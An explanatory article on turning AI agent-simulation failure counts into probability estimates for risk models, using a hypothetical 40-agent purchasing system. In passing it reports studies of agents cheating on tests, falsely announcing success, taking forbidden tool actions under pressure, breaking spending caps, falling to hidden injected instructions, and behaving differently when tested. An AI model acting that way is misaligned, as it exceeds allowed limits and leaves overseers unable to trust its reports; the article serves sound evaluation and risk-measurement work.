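# Turning agent-simulation outcomes into probability estimates for risk models

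## What a simulated frequency is and what a risk model needs

Companies and outside testers often run AI agents in simulations before deployment and count how often something harmful happens. Risk assessors instead need the rate at which that harm will occur in real use. Estimating that rate from the count takes some statistics and a good deal of judgement. Much of the method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where people have been estimating the probabilities of rare accidents since the mid-20th century.

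### Agents, runs and scenarios

An AI agent is a program that works on a task in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. A large language model does the planning. The software around it turns the model's text into actions, such as sending an email or posting a payment, and feeds the results back to the model.

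Agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows, even if only through messages or a file that one writes and another reads. They may all be copies of one design, but each copy's behaviour depends on its own history.

In an agent simulation, testers run the actual models, ideally with the prompts and tools they will have in deployment, but replace the world around them, such as banks, suppliers and customers, with software, sometimes another language model. A scenario is the starting situation, which consists of the task, the environment, the tools, the other agents and any pressures on the agents. A run is one execution of the scenario from start to finish. Testers repeat each scenario because language models choose their words partly at random, so the outcome can vary. The simulated frequency is the share of runs in which the harmful event occurred.

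Some failures arise only when agents interact, which is a reason to simulate the whole population even though testing agents one at a time is much cheaper. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent trusts the figure and places rush orders for 105,000 units. The purchasing agent did its own job correctly, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as broad kinds of multi-agent failure, and cites experiments in which populations of agents developed a collective bias that the individual agents did not show.

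*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates office workflows. In one, five service agents deal in turn with the same customer. Each may grant credits up to its own limit, and the company also caps the total per customer. The agents broke that cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). The result depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the cap in 2 of its 6 runs, and Mistral Large 3 broke it in all 6. The result also depended on the set-up, which included an opportunistic customer and, in some runs, stronger pressure to hit performance targets. The 78% is therefore not an estimate of how often real service desks overpay.

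There is little deployment data to use instead of simulations. Among the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare outside coding.

### What goes into a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A risk model turns this definition into a calculation, usually with three terms: how often a harmful sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end once started, and how much harm it then does. The organisation SaferAI multiplies these three terms in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

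Suppose, with made-up figures, that 20 fake invoices a year reach a company. An agent checks each one and misses 1 in 10, and a second agent checks whatever the first let through and also misses 1 in 10. The company then pays 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 fake invoices a year, or one every five years. At $30,000 each, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. (An average of this kind is not enough for everyone. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that a risk-averse decision maker also needs the chances of the extreme losses.)

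Analysts usually draw the middle term as a tree. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. For example, "Fake invoice paid" requires that the invoice arrives AND the first check fails AND the second check fails. The first check fails if the agent skips it OR the supplier record is out of date. An event tree works forwards from the arrival of the invoice and branches at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works, with a probability on every branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree on a complex engineered system.

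Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that the second agent is no worse on the invoices that fooled the first than on other invoices. If both agents run on the same model, they may well miss the same forgeries. In the worst case, the second agent catches nothing that the first missed, and the company pays 2 fake invoices a year, ten times as many as the multiplication gives. The correct figure for the second check is its chance of failing given that the first has failed, which is hard to guess. A simulation of the whole system has an advantage here because both agents check the same invoice, so it can count how often both fail.

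That count's place in the risk model is less obvious. Jackson and colleagues observe that evaluation results do not map cleanly onto the parameters of risk models, and the fake invoices show one reason. If the testers put a fake invoice into every run, the simulated frequency estimates only the middle term, and someone still has to find out how many fake invoices arrive in a year. If each run is an ordinary week that may or may not include a fake invoice, the simulated frequency already contains the first two terms. An analyst who mistakes one design for the other will either count the starting frequency twice or leave it out.

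### Forty purchasing agents

A hypothetical company plans to hand its purchasing to 40 agents that share one ledger. Its managers worry about large payments to unverified suppliers, so the event is an executed payment above $10,000 to such a supplier. A payment that an agent drafts but a control blocks does not count. The exposure unit, meaning what the probability is "per", is one working week of the whole 40-agent system. Testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, for a total of 1,000 simulated weeks, and the event occurs in 8 of them.

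What probability should the company enter in its risk model?

The obvious candidate is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8% a week. The unit matters a great deal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that a harm can be improbable in any single interaction and quite probable over a year. If each real week carried the same 0.8% chance, independently of the others, the company would have about a one in three chance of at least one such payment in a 50-week year. It is harder to determine whether the company should believe the 0.8% figure.

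### Four reasons to distrust the 0.8%

That figure mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell distinguishes using the example of a die. The first is chance variation. You know that each face of a balanced die has a probability of 1/6, but you still cannot predict the next throw. The second is lack of knowledge, as when the die may be loaded and you do not know the probabilities themselves.

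The company faces both. If the chance of the event in a simulated week were 0.8%, a fresh batch of 1,000 weeks would produce between 5 and 11 events about four times in five. The company has only one batch, so it cannot tell whether its 8 events came from a rate of 0.8% or from one somewhat higher or lower. This uncertainty comes from having too few runs, and a million simulated weeks would largely remove it, fixing the rate to within about two hundredths of a percentage point. But however many weeks the company ran, the result would still be the rate in the simulator under those 50 scenarios.

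The mix of scenarios is a separate source of error. Each of the 50 scenarios got the same number of runs, so each counts for 2% of the total, but real weeks are unlikely to divide so evenly. Statisticians would call the mix of situations expected in deployment the target distribution, and the mix that the testers simulated the sampling distribution. Suppose that all 8 events fell in a single scenario, say a quarter-end rush with a new supplier, so that the event occurred in 8 of its 20 runs, or 40%. If such weeks make up one real week in ten, they contribute 4 percentage points to the weekly rate, but if they make up one in 500, the same runs give a contribution of 0.08 percentage points, which is fifty times smaller.

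A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, then has to decide from the record of each run whether the event happened. All of these graders make mistakes, and when events are rare, even small error rates can badly distort the count. A grader that raises a false alarm in one harmless week out of 250 will add about four events to 1,000 weeks, which would be half of the company's eight. A grader that misses real events lowers the count.

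Language models acting as graders also disagree with each other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Averaging over more judges reduces this part of the variance, but adding more test items does not. The problem is much smaller when the outcome can be computed from a ledger, and Ma and colleagues computed their cap violations from the recorded payments. The purchasing company can do the same for the amount paid. The supplier's status is harder to establish, since an agent with write access to the supplier register could have marked the supplier as verified an hour before the payment went out.

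Even with plenty of runs, a realistic mix of scenarios and a faultless grader, the company's simulated rate could still differ from the real one, because the simulated suppliers, staff and software do not behave like the real ones. This difference is simulator error. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reports a comparison of simulated and human customers on retail tasks. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite, and the agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Those were success rates on ordinary tasks, so the 9-point figure can't be applied to an event that occurs in fewer than one week in a hundred. More worryingly, tests with simulated customers made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would have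 fixed both errors.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues mention more ordinary gaps too. Short runs can miss behaviour that emerges only after agents have adapted to one another, and reduced sets of tools can hide an agent's inability to choose between tools when it has many. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. To compensate, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n, which is larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With n = 3, the company would enter 2.4% a week. This makes the distrust explicit, but the size of n rests on judgement, and multiplying does not help when the simulated count is zero.

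Combining all these defects into one overall score does not help much with a rate, because errors in a rate have a direction and can partly cancel out. For example, a grader that flags too many cases can partly offset a simulator that is too tame. Caban offers a similar score for benchmarks as a heuristic, multiplying the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users and of the grading. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave 42% of the valid signal, which shows how weaknesses compound. But the purchasing company could not tell from that 42% whether to move its 0.8% up or down.

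### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

Many simulations were never meant to produce a rate. In red teaming, testers deliberately make conditions worse by giving contradictory instructions, breaking a tool, or planting a malfunctioning agent. Reid and colleagues recommend this over repeatedly simulating normal conditions when the aim is to explore rare failures. For that purpose they are surely right, because a thousand simulated weeks of normal conditions may never include the combination of events that defeats the controls.

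The resulting frequency, however, no longer refers to anything in deployment. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about checking automated graders. An audit of hard cases can reveal failures, but it cannot give a rate for the target population unless there is a justified account of how the cases were sampled and they are weighted accordingly. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider benchmark results in general most useful for showing that a capability exists, and poor evidence of how likely it is to be used.

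One event is enough to find a failure. Ma and colleagues traced how the service agents came to overshoot the cap, changed the workflow, and saw no violation in 20 new runs with one model. They could do this without knowing how often real customers collect credits from five desks in a row.

So it matters how the purchasing company chose its 50 scenarios. If the testers picked them because they looked dangerous, the 8 events are good evidence of a weakness in the payment controls, and the company should fix it. But the events are a poor basis for estimating the weekly rate until someone can say how much more often those situations came up in the test than they will in the purchasing department. Fixing the weakness would also change the system that produced the 8 events, so the company would need new runs to estimate the new system's rate.

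## Defining the event, the exposure and the outcome check

The same 8 events give the purchasing company very different rates depending on the unit of exposure. The 0.8% is the rate per system-week, meaning one week of the whole system. Each of the 1,000 simulated weeks contains 40 agents, so the runs also amount to 40,000 agent-weeks, and the rate per agent-week is 0.02%. If the agents make 500 payments a week between them, and each of the 8 bad weeks contained one bad payment, the rate per payment is 0.0016%. All three rates are correct, but entering 0.02% in a risk model that expects a rate per system-week understates the risk by a factor of 40.

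In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic reports the results of one of its own tests both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent read, making 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If every attempt had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. The successes were clustered in a minority of scenarios, which the per-attempt rate alone doesn't show.

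A failure rate can therefore be interpreted only if the event, the exposure unit, the time limit and the number of agents are stated. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, would add the model, its sampling settings, the prompt, the environment and the grader. The sampling settings are easy to overlook. Many safety tests make the model always choose its most probable next word, but deployed agents nearly always choose partly at random, and rare unsafe actions tend to appear only with that randomness.

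Defining the event as "an executed payment above $10,000 to an unverified supplier" leaves open whether two payments of $6,000 to the same supplier on one afternoon count, and whether a payment still counts if the finance team reverses it on Friday or the supplier passes verification two days later. The company should settle such cases before anyone reads a log, because a tester who settles them afterwards can change a count of 8 to 5 or 12 without noticing. Suppose it decides to track split payments as a separate event, to count payments that are later reversed, and to use the supplier's status at the time of payment. A week with three such payments counts once, because the company wants the probability of at least one in a week. To add up losses, it would count each payment instead.

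### Attempts, endings and the time limit

The time limit matters because an agent that fails to get a payment approved, for example, may try again, and each try is another chance for something to go wrong. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models a run as a series of up to K attempts. Each attempt can end the run in authorised completion, a safe stop (the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a person), or an out-of-scope effect (an action takes effect outside what the operator allowed). Otherwise the run continues.

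A hazard is the probability of a particular ending at this attempt, given that the run has lasted this long. The hazards compete, since a run that has completed its task can no longer end in an out-of-scope effect. Write e(t) for the hazard of an out-of-scope effect at attempt t, and h(t) for the combined hazard of every ending. For the effect to come at attempt t, the run must first survive the t − 1 attempts before it. Adding up over all attempts gives the cumulative incidence, the probability that the effect has occurred by attempt K:

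F(K) = Σ e(t) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)), summed over t = 1 to K

If the hazards stay constant, this simplifies to:

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracketed term is the probability that the run has ended in any way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are out of scope.

Bouke's example allows 10 attempts, with no safe stops and equal hazards of completion and of an out-of-scope effect. With both hazards at 0.01, the combined hazard h is 0.02 and the cumulative incidence is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 9%. With both at 0.10, it is about 45%. In both cases half of all endings are out of scope, so with unlimited attempts both incidences would reach 50%. They differ at 10 attempts because most runs of the first process have not ended by then. If the testers allowed 50 attempts instead of 10, the 9% would rise to 32% even though the agent had not changed.

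An operator can also use the formula to find how many attempts to allow for a given level of risk. If the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of an out-of-scope effect and both hazards are 0.01, the limit is 5 attempts, since a sixth would raise the total chance to 5.7%. If both hazards are 0.10, even one attempt exceeds the acceptable risk. Both answers depend on the strong assumption that hazards are constant. An agent that has information about its remaining attempts may behave differently with two left than with twenty, in which case a rate measured under one budget does not apply to another.

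Giving agents the option to stop can greatly change the result. Bouke cites a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so any pass is a form of cheating. When the testers let GPT-5 flag a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The published totals don't show whether the model stopped before cheating or became less inclined to cheat at all. Either way, if deployed agents will be able to hand tasks to a human, a simulation without that option could give a rate several times too high.

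Some runs end only because they hit a limit. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 runs had used up their computing budget after three of the five working days. Counting them as full weeks without an event would be wrong, because they never reached Thursday or Friday. Counting each as three-fifths of a week gives 920 weeks of exposure and a rate of 0.87%. This is reasonable if the cut-off was unrelated to the event. But if those runs exhausted their budget because the agents kept retrying a refused payment, the two missing days may have been the most dangerous in the test, and the right solution is to run them to the end.

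### The agent's attempt and the control that should block it

Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt included a successful one.

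Suppose the purchasing company's logs show 8 payments that went out and 24 more that an agent drafted but a control blocked. The simulated payment system therefore blocked 75% of 32 attempts. If the real system blocks 95% of such attempts, the expected count of executed payments falls from 8 to 1.6 per 1,000 weeks. The company can make this adjustment only if it logs blocked attempts as well as executed payments.

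The adjustment is rough because the two factors affect each other. A blocked agent may try again or try something else, so tightening the control can change the number of attempts. Bouke says the split does not separate a fixed property of the agent from a fixed property of its surroundings. Still, the split guards against the serious mistake of reading a count of zero as evidence that agents made no attempts. Another study in the same review found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, but its software blocked the prohibited tools, so the count would have been zero however often the agents tried.

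Published evaluations rarely record enough to do any of this. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations dated between January 2025 and September 2026, and 79 of them did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of elapsed time. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. None recorded everything needed to estimate the whole process.

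Bouke designed both the model and the audit, so the audit's questions are weighted towards what the model needs. Some of the coding was also uncertain. A second reader who checked a sample of 30 evaluations agreed on the attempt unit only half the time. However, resolving every doubtful answer in the evaluations' favour would still not have produced a complete record.

As a minimum, Bouke proposes recording one row of data per attempt. Each row holds the scenario, the model, the agent, the attempt number, the budget, whether the agent knew the budget, how the attempt ended, whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect, and whether the agent tried to stop and the software allowed it. These details are easy to log during a simulation and very hard to reconstruct later.

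### From one agent to forty

Sometimes only a per-agent probability is available. Suppose each of the 40 purchasing agents has a 1% chance of causing the event in a given week. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one event that week is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%.

Independence is still an assumption when agents cannot communicate, since they may share a model, a task or an environment. Without any assumption about dependence, the 1% figure only limits the probability that at least one agent fails in a given week to between 1%, if all the agents fail in the same weeks, and 40%, if no two ever do.

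*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The association also appeared in set-ups where the agents never saw each other's output, so it cannot be explained only by one agent's failure spoiling the other's input, as could have happened in some set-ups. It was weaker, but still present, when the agents ran on models from different vendors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) suggests it persists because agents built on different models usually still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

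This kind of dependence can lower or raise the probability of harm. If the two agents in that experiment failed equally often, each failed on about 38% of missions, and at least one failed on 40%, compared with 62% if their failures were independent. So when any single failure is enough to cause the harm, shared weaknesses lower the probability towards the lower bound. They raise it when the harm requires several failures at once, as with a fake invoice that has to pass two checks.

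The range from 1% to 40% also holds only if the 1% is the rate for an agent working among the other 39. An agent tested alone is not exposed to other agents' errors, such as the misread order figure that Reid and colleagues describe. If its rate rises to 3% when it works with the others, the probability for the system could exceed 40%. The purchasing company avoids this problem by simulating all 40 agents together and counting system-weeks. Its 0.8% already applies to the whole system, though that system has 40 agents, not 400.

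### When the grader is wrong

So far we have counted events as if every log were read correctly. Suppose instead that a language model grades 10,000 runs, and that the event truly occurs in 0.1% of them. The model catches 90% of real events (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 9 of the 10 real events and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs. That is 1.09% of all runs, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are correct.

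A grader that is good by most standards can still raise mostly false alerts when rogue runs are rare. The best grader in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue runs, with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Because 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, 60% of its alerts were right. If only 0.1% of runs were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right at the same error rates.

If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged share is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share of runs times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in this form:

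true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example this is (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%, as it should be.

Suppose the true false-positive rate is 1% but the analyst uses 0.9%. The corrected estimate becomes 0.21%, double the true value. If the analyst uses 1.1%, the estimate falls below zero. The correction subtracts nearly all of the flagged share, so a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the estimate.

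Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled harmless runs. If 1,000 such runs produced 10 false alarms, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected estimate anywhere from zero to about 0.7%.

Epidemiologists faced this problem in the spring of 2020. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes an early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, where the test's false-positive rate was about 0.5% but might have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. The survey estimated that 1.2% of people had been infected, before weighting for demographics. One reanalysis gave a range of 0% to 2.1%.

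*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In one example, where the grader marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 hand-labelled cases reduce the interval's width to 10 percentage points. That may be narrow enough for a benchmark score, but it is too wide to be useful for an event that occurs once in a thousand runs. For such an event, the formula multiplies the uncertainty in the sensitivity by the square of the event rate, or one in a million, so nearly all the hand-labelling should go to harmless runs.

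The share of runs that a grader flags can be used to check its false-positive rate without further labelling. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* uses the fact that, for any test better than chance, the share of positive results is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. A grader that flags 1.09% of runs therefore can't have a false-positive rate of 2% on those runs, sampling error aside. If a hand-labelled sample gives an estimate of 2%, the sample probably does not resemble the runs.

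### Reading the flagged runs and some of the others

Reading the flagged runs is usually better than correcting for the automatic grader's false positives. The example has only 109 flagged runs. A person who reads them all will discard about 100 false alarms, and the grader's false-positive rate will then hardly matter.

The second reader should try to refute each flag, because first readings tend to flag too many cases. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round of review, with instructions to refute them, confirmed 85.

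The count still omits events that the grader missed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends auditing runs chosen at random with known probabilities. Suppose the testers read all 109 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the 9,891 unflagged ones. Each event they find among the unflagged runs counts as about ten, because each of those runs had about a one in ten chance of selection. The estimated total is therefore about 19 if the sample includes the single missed event and 9 if it doesn't. This estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one case. It requires 1,109 readings, compared with 38,000 for the correction.

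The random audit also works when the grader's error rates differ from one system to another, as they often do. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-agent runs in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest, though they note that length may not be the cause. In their own partly synthetic benchmark of four agents, they corrected every agent's score with one pair of error rates and never recovered the true ranking in 250 repetitions. The largest bias was about 25 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 points with random audits. A simulated week with 40 agents produces a very long record, so error rates measured on short conversations are a poor guide to the grader's errors on it.

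Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when the answers came from different models. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. The correction formula divides by this difference, so a value of 0.18 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference for each model, with an interval, before relying on a corrected figure.

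To validate a grader, the testers should therefore have people label a random sample of runs from the same system, under the same scenarios, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should report both error rates with the counts behind them, look separately at long and short runs, and repeat the validation when the agents' model changes. A random sample will contain almost no real events, so the testers will have to estimate sensitivity from planted events, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

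A grader that flags nothing is especially suspect. In another of Zhang and colleagues' batches, the automatic gate passed all 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No formula can recover a rate from zero flags. The language model behind the gate did detect many such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations, but its scoring form had no category for them, so 113 were filed under "brand voice". The gate also ignored those scores and failed a conversation only for a technical fault or a broken hard-coded check. A grader's form therefore needs a category for the event, and flags in that category must change the count.

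### Checking the ledger, not the agent's report

A program that reads the ledger avoids much of this trouble, but an agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the underlying databases in nearly 10,000 customer-service runs. On airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failed runs, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. In a second set of tasks, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they filed an explicit status.

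Language models grading the same records helped little, because confident closing messages misled them too. On the customer-service runs, the best grader would have told a false success from a real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A check of the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on one customer-service benchmark, depending on the model, concealed a violation along the way. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect final score broke at least one required procedure. Whether such violations matter depends on the event being estimated. A payment that goes out on Tuesday and comes back on Thursday leaves the closing balance unchanged, so the purchasing company has to check the full list of transactions. If its event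 were "an agent skips the second approval", even that list might not show whether the event occurred.

When a program can decide only some cases, *ScopeBench* (2026) offers a sensible compromise. It counts the violations that a program can verify and adds the share that a language model flags among the remaining runs. It also reports a version corrected for the grader's errors, but only as a sensitivity check. This limited use seems right because the correction can be very unstable when events are rare.

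The purchasing company does not need a language model to count events. The ledger contains all the necessary information except the supplier's status, which the testers check in a separate copy of the register. The agents cannot edit this copy, and the testers update it only when the simulated verification team approves a supplier. The testers read all 8 flagged weeks and a random sample of the other 992, in case some payments reach suppliers by a route that the program does not search. Suppose they confirm all 8 events and find no others in the sample, so the count stays at 8.

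## Choosing the scenarios and their weights

The company's 8 events came from 50 scenarios that its testers chose, and a different choice would have produced a different count. A simulated frequency is an average in which every class of scenario counts in proportion to its share of the runs:

simulated frequency = Σ (share of runs in the class) × (event rate in the class), summed over all classes

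To estimate the event rate in deployment, an analyst keeps the simulated event rate for each class but weights it by the class's share of real use instead of its share of the runs. Statisticians call the classes strata and the procedure stratified reweighting. Pollsters do the same when pensioners are overrepresented in a survey.

The company's scenarios fall into three classes. In a routine week, the agents reorder from suppliers they have used before. In a supplier-change week, at least one supplier is new or has new bank details. In an outage week, the supplier register is down part of the time, and the agents cannot check which suppliers are verified during the outage. The testers wrote 20 routine scenarios, 20 with a supplier change and 10 with an outage, and ran each one 20 times. In the company's purchasing records, the three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of weeks.

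| Class of week | Runs | Events | Event rate | Share of runs | Share of real weeks | Contribution to the weekly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Supplier change | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 40% | 9% | 0.045% |
| Outage | 200 | 6 | 3% | 20% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All weeks | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.075% |

The estimate falls from 0.8% to 0.075% a week, less than a tenth of the raw figure. The chance of at least one such payment in a 50-week year falls from one in three to just under 4%. (The routine class contributes nothing only because 400 runs produced no event, which does not make its true rate zero.)

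The testers were still right to simulate 200 outage weeks. In a sample with the real proportions, only 10 of the 1,000 weeks would have had an outage, and at an event rate of 3% all 10 would probably have passed without an event.

Reweighting corrects the share of each class but not the mix of scenarios within it. Suppose the register is down all day in three of the ten outage scenarios, and all 6 events occurred in those 60 runs. The event rate is then 10% for all-day outages and zero for shorter ones. If only one real outage in ten lasts all day, the rate for outage weeks falls from 3% to 1%, and the weekly estimate drops again, to 0.055%. The company could put all-day outages in their own class. But splitting a class leaves fewer runs in each part, so it makes sense only where the event rate differs a lot between the parts and someone knows their real shares.

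### How much published rates depend on the scenarios

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task and two tools, one safe and one that the instructions expressly forbade. The safe tool always returned an error, which the agent learned was not its own fault, so it could finish the task only by using the forbidden tool. Messages then raised the pressure step by step, for example with urgent deadlines, warnings about lost revenue or hints that oversight was weak. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that, on average, models chose the harmful option 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time with it.

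The names of the tools mattered even more for some models. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, such as "enable direct log access mode" instead of "force privilege escalation for log access". The tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same.

These are 2025 models, but the arithmetic applies to any model. If half of the scenarios include pressure, the average rate is 33%, and if one in ten does, it is 21%. All these figures also assume that the safe tool keeps failing. Sehwag and Siegel conclude that models chose the harmful option in nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios, but this is true only of the benchmark's scenarios. If the safe tool kept failing like this on one task in 1,000 in real use, always under pressure, the same behaviour would lead to a harmful choice on about 0.05% of tasks.

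*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating in ten categories of task, including mathematical research, office work and board games. In most of them, the agent could find something planted for the test, such as another candidate's answer. The overall score weights every category equally. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% overall, with 62% in mathematical research, between 10% and 20% in four other categories and zero in the remaining five. A mathematics department and a software company should therefore expect very different rates of cheating from the same model.

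The weights can also decide which of two models looks safer. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same overall scores, 46% and 47%. In office work, Fable cheated every time and Astra 55% of the time, while in creative writing Fable cheated 5% of the time and Astra 35%.

Cheating rates can vary even within a narrow category such as chess. Phan and colleagues repeated another tester's chess experiment, in which the agent could reach a chess engine, but changed one sentence of the prompt. Instead of describing a test of the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, the new sentence described a test of its chess ability with other players. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, with 20 runs in each condition. The software around the model also affects the rate. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of runs with its developer's own software and 97% with a general-purpose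 alternative. The purchasing company should therefore simulate its agents with the prompts and software they will have in deployment, since weights for the three classes of week cannot correct for a different prompt.

The security company Gray Swan also measures cheating, on what it describes as ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table compares the tracker's rates, as listed in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, with those that Phan and colleagues found.

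| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT Astra | 47% (version 6) | 0.8% (version 6.2) |

Only the first three rows compare the same version of a model. All three models have lower rates in the tracker, and the order of Gemini and Grok reverses. In the last two rows, the newer version may cheat less, or Gray Swan's scenarios may prompt less cheating, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. The tests may also differ in what counts as cheating and in the software around the model, so the scenario mix may not explain the whole gap even in the first three rows.

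Neither test measures how often an agent at work will have a chance to cheat. Several of the CheatBench tasks also make honest success practically impossible. In one, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle by eye, but the checker rejects the correct count and accepts only a planted number. The resulting rate applies to situations where honest work keeps failing and the agent has access to an answer.

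TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate adds up. An agent that cheats on 4.1% of its chances will cheat about twice in a five-day week if it has ten chances a day, but about once every two years if it has one a month.

### Scenarios written by a language model

The purchasing company at least knows its sampling distribution, because its testers decided to write 20, 20 and 10 scenarios. Many testers have a language model write the scenarios, since writing thousands by hand takes too long. If they ask a model for 1,000 realistic weeks in a purchasing department, nobody has decided how many will contain an outage. The testers can count the scenarios in each class afterwards, but only for the classes they think of.

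The probability that a language model assigns to a scenario's text is the probability of that exact wording given the prompt. It has no known relation to how often purchasing departments lose access to their supplier registers.

Later steps change the mix further. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, divided unsafe behaviour into 16 kinds. For each kind, experts wrote seven scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more based on them. A filter then kept 60 of those, chosen for quality and to limit overlap in themes or tools. Each kind therefore has 67 scenarios, or 6.25% of the total, however common it is in practice. Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of the resulting episodes on average. This figure can help compare agents, but it depends on the equal shares, the filter and the experts' seven examples.

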